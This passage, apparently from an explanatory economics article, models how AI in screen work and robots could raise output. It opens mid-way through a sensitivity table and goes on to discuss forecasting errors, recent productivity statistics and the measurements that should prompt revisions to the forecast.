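|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 51 | 98 | 3.2 |
| Robots delayed 5 years | 24 | 72 | 99 | 3.6 |
| Robots delayed 20 years | 10 | 23 | 89 | 2.9 |
| AI on screens spreads in 10 years | 23 | 54 | 98 | 2.8 |
| AI on screens spreads in 40 years | 10 | 41 | 95 | 3.3 |
| Robots spread in 10 years | 15 | 86 | 99 | 6.4 |
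| Robots spread in 40 years | 15 | 33 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 10% never automated | 18 | 76 | 166 | 4.8 |
| 40% never automated | 11 | 30 | 48 | 1.6 |
| σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 38 | 163 | 392 | 7.5 |

Over ten years, the robots' delay and the speed at which AI spreads through screen work matter about equally. Either can move the gain from 10 per cent to well over 20. How fast robots spread makes no difference by year 10, because they are then at 10 per cent of their eventual use in every version with a ten-year delay. Their speed matters a great deal for the following decade and for the height of the peak.

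Over forty years, the share of work that nobody ever automates matters most. Halving that share raises the gain from 98 to 166 per cent, while halving the delay adds one percentage point. Someone planning for 2066 should therefore study which tasks robots will never do. For 2036, it is more useful to study when robots will start doing paid work in large numbers.

Changing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 has a larger effect than any other change at every date in the table. More research on robots won't settle the value of σ, so the best a forecaster can do is run the whole calculation at both values and report both results.

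The illustration understates the gain by leaving displaced workers idle and overstates it by treating robots as free and unlimited. Setting r at 20 per cent also requires robots to make a good part of today's machines and buildings abundant, which they could do only by building more of them. Adding the full gain from robots to the 48 per cent figure for screen work would be a mistake, because robots would take over some of the jobs that displaced office workers had moved into.

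The assumption that output rises in proportion to use is also debatable. It fits an economy in which fully automated firms gradually replace the others. If every firm automates one task after another, the tasks not yet automated hold back output for longer. In that case, the formula for perfect automation puts the gain from robots at 20 per cent halfway through their spread, compared with 29 per cent in the illustration. The total gain is the same in the end, so growth would be slower at first and faster later.

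### Common errors

A delay in automation is easy to mistake for a permanent limit on it. In the table, an economy whose robots are delayed by twenty years has gained 10 per cent by year 10, and one that never automates 40 per cent of its work has gained 11 per cent. By year 40, the first has gained 89 per cent and the second 48 per cent. A forecaster who sees a small gain in 2036 needs to find out whether robots are late or whether firms have tried them and found no use for them.

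Another error is to count what AI can do as if firms were already doing it. If AI could do all screen work today and a forecaster counted the whole gain at once, screen work would contribute 19 per cent by year 10 instead of 9. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete measures technical feasibility and does not show whether using them is profitable. That depends on the cost of running the model, which outsiders can estimate from chip and memory prices, and on the cost of fitting it into a firm's systems, which is much harder to observe.

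Counting every firm that has tried AI as an adopter is a milder form of this error. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI was 19.8 per cent in early May 2026 and 25.0 per cent at the start of November. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, that pace would take use from 10 to 90 per cent in about seven years. The pace is uncertain because the bureau changed its question in October. The survey also counts a firm that drafts one letter a week with AI as a user. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among typical American firms as widespread but shallow. The executives surveyed for the paper attributed their gains mainly to innovation and extra demand, and less to cost cuts. Such gains take longer to reach output than wage savings do, because customers have to buy the new product.

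Applying one lag to every sector gives the wrong adoption path even if the average lag is right. Syverson finds the most AI use in information, finance and professional services, and the least in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. If half of the economy takes 10 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent AI use and the other half takes 40, average use is 58 per cent in year 10 and 87 per cent in year 30. Using the 25-year average for every sector would give 39 and 96 per cent, which is too low at first and too high later. Fast early growth in office-based sectors is therefore weak evidence that construction will catch up soon.

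A boom in data-centre construction can also look like a productivity gain. GDP includes a new data centre as soon as it is built, whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Soto and colleagues that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent. The contribution would have been larger if less of the equipment had been imported, because net imports of computers and parts alone subtracted 0.45 points.

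Construction adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If spending on data centres is 2 per cent of GDP and rises by 30 per cent in a year, it adds 0.6 percentage points to that year's growth. If it stays at that higher level the next year, it adds nothing to growth. Some of the spending goes towards higher prices rather than more equipment, since Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips. The lasting gain comes later, from the work that customers do with the computers, and the S-curve for screen work already includes it. A forecaster who adds the boom to the S-curve and projects both forward counts part of AI's effect twice.

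### What productivity statistics can confirm

American output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent outside farming in the latest year and fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing, but one year is too short a period to show a trend. Since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year outside farming, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. In manufacturing it has grown by 0.3 per cent a year, up from 0.1 per cent. The choice of series also matters. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose by 5.0 per cent in the latest year, and someone could cite that figure alone as evidence of an AI boom.

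Syverson dates the faster growth from about mid-2022, when it settled at around 2.2 per cent a year. Spending on AI was still small then, so AI probably did not start the acceleration by itself. He also found that sectors using more AI had a larger pickup in their contribution to productivity growth, but he could not rule out chance. Retail weakens the pattern most, because its productivity accelerated sharply with little AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson admits that leaving out an inconvenient sector is risky.

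Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reach a similar conclusion from more detailed industry data in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but AI use explains little of the change in overall productivity growth. The gains are also concentrated. They put the combined contribution of all industries to productivity growth since late 2022 at about 2.5 percentage points a year, more than double the 1.2 points before the pandemic, but the weakest industries, with roughly 64 per cent of the economy's value added, together contributed nothing.

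Other estimates are also inconclusive. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no economy-wide link but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive. Carollo and colleagues judge that the overall effect has been small so far. A contribution of zero to 0.2 percentage points a year would fit most of this evidence, although unrecorded investment in training and new procedures could be hiding a larger one.

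The baseline illustration fails this check. With AI at 10 per cent of its eventual use in 2026, screen work should already be adding 0.3 points a year, almost half of the acceleration that Syverson measures. If it is actually adding 0.2 points, AI will reach the 10 per cent mark about three years from now, and the gain in year 10 falls from 15 to 12 per cent. If it is adding 0.1 points, reaching the mark will take about six years. These differences are too small to measure reliably, but they can move the whole screen-work curve by several years.

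Revisions, which can arrive as much as three years late, make such small differences even harder to see. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Its output figures stayed the same, so average productivity growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. That change is as large as the whole effect that AI may be having.

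Even with perfect data, it would take years to confirm that productivity growth had sped up. Suppose annual growth normally varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average for reasons unrelated to AI. The uncertainty in an average over n years is then 1.5/√n, so it would take nine years for a one-point rise to be twice as large as the uncertainty. A half-point rise would take 36 years. Most decisions that depend on whether growth has sped up will therefore be made before the national productivity figures can confirm it.

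### Measurements that should change the forecast

More specific measurements can show sooner which input is wrong. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity growth in sectors highly exposed to AI, such as information and finance, increasingly exceeds growth in sectors with little exposure, such as construction and transport. By July 2026 productivity was growing faster in the exposed sectors, but the trends had stayed fairly consistent. The comparison is imperfect because the sectors may differ for other reasons, and AI can also raise productivity in sectors with little exposure, as when a builder uses it to design houses.

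The next table gives a measurement for each main input. The thresholds are rough judgements to go with the illustration.

| Input | Baseline | What to measure | When to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of AI's spread in screen work | 10% of eventual use in 2026 | Productivity growth in highly exposed sectors compared with the least exposed | Move the start later if the gap has not widened by 2029 |
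| Speed of that spread | 20 years | Share of working hours in which people use AI | Shorten it if this share keeps doubling in less than three years while it is still small |
| Delay before robots | 10 years | Hours of paid work between human interventions | Cut it to about five years if robots regularly work whole shifts unaided in ordinary plants by 2029 |
| Speed of robots' spread | 20 years | Number of robots doing paid physical work that people used to do | Shorten it if, after the first large deployments, the number still doubles every year or two |
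| Share never automated | 20% | Spending on tasks that robots have not yet done commercially | Lower it if robots begin paid work in care or building repair |
| σ | 0.3 | Customers' spending on AI as a share of income, while its price falls | Raise it if the share keeps growing for many years |

Estimates of σ should count what customers pay to use AI and leave out what AI companies spend on data centres. The companies are building for demand they expect, so their spending could rise for years even if σ is low. Customers' spending will also rise at first simply because AI is new. Only a share that keeps growing after most firms have adopted AI would be good evidence for a higher σ.

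While use of a technology is still small, an S-curve doubles about every 0.16 × T years, where T is the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent. T is therefore roughly six times the doubling time, so a technology that doubles every two years would take about 12 or 13 years. The number of humanoids now doubles every five or six months, which would give about three years. That is far too short, because most of them entertain people or collect training data. The count has to include only robots that do useful work, and it should cover several years, since electric motors also spread much faster at first than they did later.

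No one has tested a full set of these inputs against experience. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review published in April 2026, found no models with validated parameters linking AI's capabilities to changes in society. It rates the robustness of economic impact forecasts as low and that of trends in computing power and investment as high. It cautions against letting any single indicator trigger a decision automatically, because people disagree about what a milestone means even after AI reaches it.

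The review recommends forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, so that forecasters build up a track record. Someone using the illustration could do the same alone. Before the end of 2026, they could write down how many robots will be working in warehouses at the end of 2027, how long those robots will run between interventions and what share of working hours will involve AI. If the results are higher than predicted two years running, the assumed delay and spread times are probably too long.
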